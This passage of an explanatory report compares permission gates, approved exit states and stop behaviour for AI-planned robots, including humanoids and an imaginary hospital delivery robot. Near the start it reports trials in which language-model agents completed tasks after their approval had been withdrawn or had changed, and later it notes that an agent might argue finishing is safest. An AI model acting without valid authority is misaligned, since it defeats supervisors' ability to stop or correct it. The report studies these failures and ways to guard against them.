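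Santos-Grueiro also tested how language models respond when an approval or a condition behind it changes partway through a task. The instructions allowed the agent to proceed only while both still held. Without a notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 of 36 trials and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 trial and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none, but two smaller models still did so in 10 and 15 trials.

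Giving the models a tool to check the approval's status was less dependable than giving them a notice. GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool after the change in 34 trials and acted without authority in two. Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 trials and acted without authority in 22. A gate at the point where the change took effect blocked every unauthorised action.

Such a gate has to find a single approval that is both active and for the current weight. Suppose a supervisor approves lifting a 200 kg pallet, and someone then loads it to 400 kg. The supervisor approves the new weight but later withdraws that approval. A gate that checks the two conditions separately could allow the lift, because the first approval is still active and the second matches the current weight, although nobody now approves lifting 400 kg. The approval also has to remain valid throughout the lift, which takes several seconds, much as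 a programmer has to keep holding an enabling switch.

More frequent approval requests don't solve the problem, because they cause approval fatigue. Rahmati and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Android phones in which 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3% could correctly answer three questions about them. Robots could produce many more requests than phones. If each of ten robots takes 200 actions an hour and refers 10% of them to the same supervisor, that person has to make a decision every 18 seconds on average.

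Sinha and colleagues warn that too many referrals can overwhelm operators and slow the robots down. A policy can avoid some referrals by modifying actions instead, as when the robot in the shared workspace grasped more slowly and with less force. The supervisor then has more time for requests that limits on force or speed cannot make safe, such as a request to give someone a particular medicine.

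## Legged robots and the withdrawal of permission in mid-action

A supervisor who withdraws permission during a movement usually wants the robot to stop, and the simplest way to do that is to cut its power. This works for a factory arm with good brakes, but a robot balancing on two legs falls over with whatever it is carrying.

### Three ways to stop a robot that balances

Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, says in Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses* that legged robots "are balancing all the time — which means they could fall". Locking the joints would not reliably prevent a fall, because a walking robot often has to take another step to stay upright.

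*Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the company's newest humanoid is nearly 6 feet (1.8 metres) tall and weighs 284 pounds (129 kg). If its centre of mass dropped 0.8 metres in a fall, it would release about 1,000 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight falling 10 metres. It can also lift 50 pounds (23 kg), and any load it was carrying would fall with it.

The three stop categories for factory robots have different effects on a robot that must balance. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and the robot collapses. A category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power. This works only if the robot first reaches a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling. Otherwise it falls when the power is cut. In a category 2 stop, the robot stops walking but stays on its feet under power. It can resume work quickly, but it remains upright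 only as long as its battery, sensors and balance software keep working.

Both kinds of controlled stop therefore depend on the balance software. If that software fails, a separate safety controller may detect the problem but have no way to bring the robot down gently. People need to stay out of the area where the robot could land until it is sitting or kneeling.

### How Digit responds to people

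Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that by the third generation of the company's humanoid, Digit, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if communication between the two failed.

Agility later added an onboard safety controller to Digit, which steps in when the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which works if communication fails. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), the controller provides safety functions at performance level d. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* adds that after someone presses the emergency stop, the motors keep power until Digit can stop without falling over.

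Agility still kept these robots behind barriers, which take up a lot of floor space. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a company executive says that a warehouse can't wall off a 10-by-20 area for each of 150 robots. If those figures are in feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

In September 2026 Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a humanoid robot meant to work without barriers (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). It uses cameras and other sensors to look for people, and an onboard Nvidia IGX Thor computer runs the detection software. Depending on what it detects, the robot moves out of the way, stops or sits down. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes a promotional video in which it drops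 to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The robot also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves.

An Agility interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes powering off parts of the robot in response to a person. Cutting power to the arms while the legs keep balancing would prevent a blow from an arm, but the robot might drop its load.

*Built for the Real World* states only that Digit 5 will work "at a safe distance" from people. Neither it nor the Claims Journal article gives that distance or the time the robot takes to sit. Suppose the robot needs 0.2 seconds to detect a person and 2 seconds to sit down. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.5 metres in that time. Allowing another 1.8 metres in case the robot topples forward brings the safe distance to 5.3 metres. A person who came round a corner 2 metres away would reach the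 robot in 1.25 seconds, before it had finished sitting down.

Sensors elsewhere in the building could give an earlier warning. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with FORT Robotics, a supplier of safety equipment, to give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. The partnership also adds a handheld stop control for supervisors.

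It's less clear which parts of Digit 5 are safety-rated. Agility calls the human detection "safe", and Koetsier mentions an independent safety controller, but neither gives a performance level for the new model. The performance level d functions that Automation World described in 2025 belonged to an earlier Digit and did not make it safe enough to work without barriers.

Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but these come from earlier models behind barriers, so they are not evidence about the new response to people. They are also too few to confirm the failure rate that level d requires. Early access to Digit 5 begins in mid-2027. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar wheeled robots and pose a bigger risk near people.

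### Standards that are still drafts

ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively control their balance, however many legs, wheels or arms they have. Le Fil Robotique reported in September 2026 that it was the standard most likely to cover a humanoid walking in a factory and that it had no announced publication date. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028.

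Several related documents are also in preparation.

| Document | Subject | Latest listed stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Safety of industrial mobile robots that balance | Committee draft under review |
| ISO 26058-1 | Safety of other industrial mobile robots | Working draft, which excludes robots that balance |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Safety of service robots | Final approval |
| ISO 18646-5 | Measuring how well legged service robots walk | Final ballot stage in May 2026 |
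| ISO 26264-1 | Datasets for training and testing humanoids | Committee ballot from June 2026 |

The walking tests in ISO 18646-5 are not meant for checking safety requirements, so a good result would not show that a robot is safe near people. R15.108, an American technical report on balancing robots, is unfinished.

For now, manufacturers rely on barriers, general machinery law, standards such as ISO 10218, and their own risk assessments. Agility also helps write the new standards, which gives the committees practical experience, but the company has an interest in requirements that its robots can meet. For AI in safety functions, Agility proposes measuring how often the models fail, detecting those failures, and monitoring the robots after delivery for unforeseen conditions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most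 concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to standards and cybersecurity.

According to DIN, the German standards institute, the planned European version of ISO 25785-1 will not cover hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid. A pan of boiling water might fall under the same exclusion, although DIN doesn't list it.

### Why every action needs an approved exit

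*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Automation World, argues that withdrawing permission is different from an emergency stop or fault detection because a safe action can still be unauthorised. Emergency stops respond to danger, and fault detection responds to broken equipment. If a supervisor cancels an order while a robot is lifting it, neither a safety scanner nor a fault monitor will react, because nobody is in danger and the robot is working properly.

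Treating the cancellation as an emergency could create a new danger. Gill-Lakhowal points out that stopping a physical action midway can have its own risks and costs, and recommends that automation teams define approved exit states. A University of York text illustrates the costs with a robot in a manufacturing cell that suspends all movement after an unexpected event. The time needed to restore the cell varies considerably depending on when the interruption occurs.

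Some exits already exist, such as the position a valve's spring returns it to. The standards PackML (for packaging machines) and ISA-88 (for batch processes) also define commands to hold, stop or abort a process. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check which actions these commands cover. A general abort command may stop a conveyor safely without specifying what a robot should do with a full pan.

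An exit from an action also needs permission, because the robot has to keep moving to carry it out. Someone must therefore approve the exit beforehand, under a narrow permission that remains in force after the main one ends. Reactor designers similarly require protective actions to run to completion once started.

An agent that chooses how to stop after losing permission could claim that finishing the job is always safest. If the supervisor withdrew permission because the agent was behaving suspiciously, the agent should not control the stop at all. A separate controller could run a stored stopping routine instead, but on a legged robot, that controller would also need trustworthy balance software.

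### A pan of hot water

If a supervisor withdraws permission while a humanoid robot is moving a pan of hot water from a stove to a counter one metre away, the best way to end the action depends on how far the robot has got.

| Moment | Let go | Hold still under power | Return to the stove | Continue to the counter | Safest exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the handles, pan on the stove | Nothing spills | The robot stays beside a hot stove | The pan is already there | The lift begins without permission | Let go and step back |
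| Pan 20 cm above the stove | The pan drops and splashes | Safe only while grip and balance last | A short descent to a clear surface | A metre of travel over open floor | Lower the pan onto the stove |
| Pan over the floor, 30 cm from the counter | Hot water hits the floor and anyone nearby | The same risk, with no surface below | 70 cm of travel | 30 cm of travel | Put the pan on the counter |

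In the third case, the safest exit is to complete the action the supervisor has just cancelled. This is reasonable if the supervisor only wants the robot to do something else. But if the supervisor cancelled because a child had climbed onto the counter, the robot should go back to the stove. The command to withdraw permission could include a reason, such as "task cancelled" or "destination unsafe", so that the controller can choose between stored exits.

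If the robot returns the pan to a lit burner, the water may eventually boil away, so the exit should also include turning off the burner or alerting someone. If the robot's permissions cover only its arms, it can't turn off the burner unless the designer has allowed for this.

A robot's response to a nearby person may also conflict with its exit from an interrupted action. A robot that kneels while holding a pan of hot water could tilt the pan and would bring the water down to a child's height. Standing still may be safer until the robot can put the pan down. Designers have to decide which response takes priority for each kind of load.

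Even the right exit can spill water if it is too abrupt. When a pan slows down steadily, the water rises at the front edge by roughly:

rise = radius of the pan × deceleration ÷ gravity

An emergency stop designed for the shortest distance would be a poor way to stop a robot moving a pan of water when nobody is in the way. If the pan has a radius of 12 cm and is moving at 0.5 metres per second, with the water 3 cm below the rim, stopping it in 0.1 seconds makes the water rise by about 6 cm and spill. Stopping it in 0.5 seconds makes the water rise by about 1.2 cm, so it stays in the pan even if sloshing doubles the rise. The slower stop needs 12.5 cm of travel instead of 2.5 cm.

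### Withdrawing permission at random moments

Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing a system by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit plan. For the pan, engineers could use cold water and record where the pan was when permission ended, which exit the robot chose, whether it spilled anything and where it finished. Random timing helps because people choosing test points tend to pick ones they have already planned for, such as the start of the lift.

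Random tests can still miss a brief fault. If the task lasts 8 seconds and the exit fails only during a 0.2-second change of grip, each trial has a 2.5% chance of finding the fault. Engineers would need about 120 trials for a 95% chance of finding it. They should also deliberately test moments like the change of grip.

The test measures the time between the withdrawal of permission and its first effect at the actuator. Suppose the message takes 0.1 seconds to reach the robot, the permission layer checks for changes once a second, and the motor controller needs another 0.01 seconds. The delay can then be as long as 1.11 seconds, during which a pan moving at 0.5 metres per second travels about 55 cm. The pan may be above the stove when the supervisor sends the message and above the floor when it takes effect, so the controller has to choose the exit based on the later position. Checking every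 0.05 seconds would cut the longest delay to 0.16 seconds and the distance to 8 cm.

The longest delay matters more than the average, which in the first case is only 0.61 seconds. Engineers also need to measure how long the whole exit takes, because a robot that quickly starts to respond may still need several seconds to put the pan down.

If the network fails, a message withdrawing a robot's permission may never arrive. NSPE, an American society of professional engineers, warns that most places where such machines work routinely have network outages, while most designs for governing AI assume a reliable connection. One solution is a permission that expires unless the supervisor's system keeps renewing it. With a one-second limit, the robot would begin its exit from the action within about a second of losing contact. But every outage longer than that would interrupt a permitted task, and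 the robot would need to store its exits on board.

Gill-Lakhowal also recommends recording who approved the exit and what authority the robot had throughout the action. NSPE raises the same issue about an incident, investigated by Queensland's mines inspectorate, that involved a truck's return to autonomous operation. It asks what authority governed that change and whether anyone could reconstruct the sequence of decisions from verifiable evidence. In the pan example, such a record would let an investigator tell whether the robot followed its approved exit to the counter or ignored the supervisor and finished the job.

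## The schemes compared on one robot's actions

A robot that does varied work needs several kinds of gate, because a gate that suits a wheel may be useless or harmful for a hand. The example here is an imaginary hospital delivery robot with wheels, one arm and a foundation model that plans its tasks. The ranks and gates below are judgments that a hospital could reasonably dispute.

Some of the imaginary robot's details come from Moxi, a real delivery robot made by Diligent Robotics. WHYY's *‘I’m mesmerized’: Moxi the ‘cobot’ makes the rounds at Delaware hospital* gives Moxi's weight as 300 pounds (136 kg). Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital that uses Moxi, says it operates doors with its arm and carries goods in three locked drawers. The imaginary robot's planner can't be Gemini Robotics ER 2, because Google DeepMind doesn't permit its use for safety-critical work in healthcare.

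### Cost of undoing against physical reach

The table ranks eight actions from 1, the easiest to undo or the smallest in reach, to 8. How hard an action is to undo depends on both its planned result and the most likely serious mishap on an ordinary day.

| Action | How to undo it | Undo rank | What it can affect | Reach rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a camera | Turn it back | 1 | The space around the camera | 1 |
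| Open a fire door | Let it close | 2 | Everyone the door protects from smoke | 8 |
| Drive slowly, at 0.3 m/s | Drive back; a bruised foot heals | 3 | People in the way, with about 6 joules | 5 |
| Pick up a cup | Put it back, or replace it if it breaks | 4 | The cup and the shelf | 2 |
| Switch off a device at the wall | Switch it on again and restore its settings | 5 | The device and anyone who depends on it | 6 |
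| Drive fast, at 1.5 m/s | Drive back; a broken hip may never fully heal | 6 | People in the way, with about 150 joules | 7 |
| Hand over a hot drink | Take it back; a scald may leave a scar | 7 | One person's hands and lap | 4 |
| Release medicine | Take it back, but only until someone swallows it | 8 | One patient | 3 |

If the undo ranking ignored mishaps, it would absurdly rate fast driving as easier to undo than slow driving, because the robot can return from a 10-metre drive in 7 seconds at the higher speed but needs 33 seconds at the lower one.

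The two rankings differ most on the fire door and the medicine. How hard an action is to undo should normally determine the gate, provided that the robot can undo it before it hurts anyone and that someone or something will notice that it needs undoing. The latch on a medicine drawer moves only a few millimetres, but nobody can take back a swallowed dose, so a person should check before the drawer opens. A fire door affects a whole ward, but it closes within seconds, so on an ordinary day the robot can open it without asking.

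A robot can't always reverse an action in time, and people don't always notice that it needs reversing. A collision at 1.5 metres per second is over before the robot can reverse, so physical reach should determine the gate on fast driving. A wall switch takes a second to turn back on, but the robot may have left the room before anyone notices that the socket was powering an infusion pump. The switch therefore needs a stricter gate than its middling rank under either scheme would give it.

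### A gate for each action

| Action | Gate and its origin | Safe state | Likely false refusal | Likely missed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a camera | ROS 2 access control: only the navigation program may turn it | Camera stays still | A newly installed program can't look around | The navigation program points it at a patient who is undressing |
| Drive slowly | Factory robots: a safety-rated scanner stops the wheels when someone is too close | Stopped, with brakes that hold without power | The robot stops for a curtain | A foot is below the scanner's beam |
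| Drive fast | Reactors: a permissive that lasts only while two of three sensors show a clear corridor | Slow driving | A shiny floor confuses two sensors | Someone steps out of a side room |
| Pick up a cup | Gavšin's module: the robot must have a way to put it back | Cup stays on the shelf | The shelf is too crowded for a sure return | The cup holds a patient's urine sample |
| Hand over a hot drink | Permission layer of Qin and colleagues: less speed and force, with monitoring throughout | Cup upright on the robot's tray | A patient with a weak grip never gets the drink | The patient's grip fails after the robot lets go |
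| Open a fire door | Airliners: several signals must agree, here no alarm and no smoke | Door closed, robot clear of it | A false alarm delays an urgent blood sample | Smoke arrives before the alarm sounds |
| Release medicine | Nuclear weapons: a code from the pharmacy and a second person, the nurse | Drawer locked | The network fails and an urgent dose stays locked in | The pharmacy loaded the wrong medicine |
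| Switch off a device | Spacecraft: three independent controls, namely a list of permitted sockets, a nurse's button and locked covers on critical sockets | Device stays on | An overheating lamp stays on | A nurse has plugged a vital device into an ordinary socket and presses the button by mistake |

A gate designed for a factory can't simply be reused for handing someone a hot drink. A factory rule that stops the arm whenever a person is near would block every handover, so the gate has to distinguish the recipient from someone walking past. *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Agility's chief technology officer on a similar feature of Digit 5, whose response varies with "what sort of human presence is detected". A gate that distinguishes more kinds of presence can confuse them in more ways. A lid and a cooler drink would reduce the danger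 without relying on this detection, and NASA's rules likewise put design changes ahead of procedures.

The medicine lock is the closest to existing practice. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper* describes a secure compartment on Moxi that unlocks by radio frequency. Adding a code from the pharmacy would make theft harder, but each urgent dose would then depend on the hospital's network. Giving the nurse in charge a physical key would remove that dependence but weaken the lock. Wiesner's proposal to let commanders release weapon codes in an emergency involved the same tradeoff.

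Cautious driving slows a robot down. A representative of Diligent told The Robot Report that to operate safely, the first-generation Moxi "often had to move conservatively". The company promises that better sensors and models will let the second generation move more confidently, which would mean fewer false refusals. Evaluating that promise also requires a count of missed refusals, since a robot can also move faster by stopping for fewer people.

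The gates may also share parts. One scanner might serve the gates for both driving speeds and the handover, so a dirty lens could weaken all three at once.

Checking that deliveries were completed would reveal few of the actions a scheme should have refused but allowed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites simulated tests by Fan and colleagues in which 38–56% of successful runs in a set of household tasks broke at least one safety rule. A hospital robot could similarly deliver its linen on time after scraping past a drip stand. Its operators would have to search its movement records for broken limits, including those that hurt nobody.

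Qin and colleagues simulated a layer that monitored for people only under its shared-space policy. It detected 73.5% of speed violations but only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. A hospital robot should keep that policy on everywhere, even in corridors that are usually empty at night.

### A fire door during a fire

Suppose a nurse asks the robot to take linen to the next ward, and the route passes through a fire door. Opening the door is normally one of the easiest actions to undo. During a fire, though, it can let smoke into a ward where patients can't walk, and closing the door again doesn't remove the smoke. When actions are ranked by how hard they are to undo, opening the door moves from the bottom to near the top, even though the instruction and the command to the arm are the same.

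*Plan checks* made at the start of the task would miss this. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that guards that block unsafe behaviour work poorly when the instruction is neutral and the risk comes from a change in the surroundings. Such guards also abandon the task, though the hospital may still need the delivery by another route.

The right response depends on where the robot is when the alarm sounds. If it hasn't reached the door, it should leave the door closed and park where it blocks nobody. If it has just pulled the door open, it should let go and back away. If it is halfway through, stopping would prop the door open, so it should continue or reverse, whichever clears the doorway sooner. It should never hold the door shut, since a patient may be trying to get out.

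Two gates can conflict here. People hurrying past may trigger the scanner, which stops the wheels while the robot is still in the doorway. The designer has to rank the commands in advance, as reactor designers do for valves that have no single safe position. One solution is to let the robot creep out of the doorway behind a soft bumper and accept the risk that it may touch someone.

The alarm signal should reach the robot's controller without passing through the planner, and the controller should treat a lost signal as an alarm, just as the reactor breaker opens when its coil loses current. As with the breaker, the drawback is false alarms, because every network fault would keep the robot from opening fire doors until someone restored the connection.

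### How many requests one person can handle

The simplest gate for a doubtful action is to ask a person. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would still make 100 mistakes if it acted as intended 99% of the time. If it instead asked a person about 1% of its movements, it would make 100 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, they would take 50 minutes:

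minutes per day = movements × share referred × 30 ÷ 60

A hospital may have several robots. CBS News reports that one in Rochester, New York, operates eight Moxis.

| Share referred to a person | Requests per robot per day | Time for one robot | Time for eight robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 50 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 5% | 500 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |

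At 5%, reviewing requests from eight robots would fill more than four eight-hour shifts a day. Even 1% would take up most of one person's shift, and the robots would wait whenever that person was busy.

Reviewers also become less careful as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a nurse who can see the robot might do better.

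Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 of the day and 5% after that, and that dangerous requests are spread evenly through the day. The reviewer then catches 17% of them at 10 requests a day, but only 6.2% at 500. Suppose also that the wide boundary sends 500 requests a day and refers every dangerous movement, while the narrow one sends 10 and refers only 40% of dangerous movements. Review under the narrow boundary still stops slightly more of all dangerous movements, 6.8% compared with 6.2%. Both results are poor, so the other gates have to stop most of the danger, and requests should go to people mainly when they have information that the robot lacks.

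Whether 1% is a realistic share depends on the robot. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by software agents appeared irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 movements would produce 80 requests, or 40 minutes of work. However, an AI model made those classifications. A robot's share could also be much lower because it makes many small wheel and joint movements.

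The boundary is better set by counting whole actions than by counting movements. The Robot Report gives Moxi's average task time as 20 to 26 minutes, so a robot working without a break could complete at most 55 to 72 tasks a day. If the imaginary robot does 60 tasks a day and crosses three fire doors on each, asking a person at every door would take 90 minutes a day. An alarm signal can decide whether the robot may go through without taking anyone's time.

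Medicine deliveries are few enough for a person to approve each one. Diligent Robotics (2025) reports that its busiest sites complete more than 900 pharmacy deliveries a month, or about 30 a day. Thirty approvals would take 15 minutes, and a nurse has to be at the drawer anyway to collect the medicine. If the robot also needed approval to switch off ten devices a day, it would make 40 requests, covering 0.4% of its movements, and the approvals would take 20 minutes.

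The robot should therefore ask a person about medicine and wall switches, but not about routine driving, cups or fire doors. Hot drinks need a different arrangement, because a distant supervisor can't judge a patient's grip from a brief message. A nurse could record once which patients may receive hot drinks, and the robot would check that record at each handover.

Approving a plan may also work better than approving its steps. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, but it doesn't measure danger, since some of the rejections are surely matters of preference. Even if a nurse approved a delivery plan, the robot would still need the gates on the wheels, the door and the drawer.

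### The schemes side by side

The older schemes are supported by calculated failure rates, counts of independent locks or long records of testing, while those for foundation models are supported mostly by benchmark scores and simulated trials. The schemes also differ in who can change what the gate allows. With ER 2, for instance, a developer can limit the robot by leaving a control out of the planner's tools.

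| Scheme | What triggers a refusal | Who may override it | Independence from the controller | How its reliability is shown | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavšin's reversibility module | No cheap way back | The designer, through written rules | Separate module, shared sensors | Small experiments | Useful actions that nobody can undo |
| Factory robots | An open guard, a person too close, a limit exceeded | A technician with a key, under manual-mode limits | Separate safety functions | Calculated rate of dangerous failures | Speed and floor space |
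| Airliner reversers and spoilers | Signals that don't confirm a landing | Nobody, on the A320 in Warsaw | Separate locks, though wiring or sensors may be shared | Calculated rate per flight hour | Braking when the signals are late |
| Reactors | Enough channels past a limit | Operators, for some trips and only under set conditions | Separate logic, some shared sensors | Calculation and regular testing | Output lost to false trips |
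| Nuclear weapons | A missing code or the wrong signal pattern | Whoever can release the code; nobody for the pattern | Locks and barriers inside the weapon | Physical reasoning and tests of parts | Readiness if the code doesn't arrive |
| Spacecraft | Any inhibit still in place | Operators, by at least two separate actions | No single failure may remove two inhibits | A count of inhibits, with failure analysis | Reliability of functions that must work |
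| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | The planner judges a step unsafe | The developer, through the rules and tools | None, since the planner checks itself | Benchmark scores | A known failure rate |
| Permission layer of Qin and colleagues | A request or movement outside the policy | A human supervisor | Separate from the planner | Simulated trials | Direct control of the motors by the planner |
| Approved exits for legged robots | Withdrawn or expired permission | The supervisor, by renewing it | Still needs the balance software | Proposed tests at random moments | An immediate stop |
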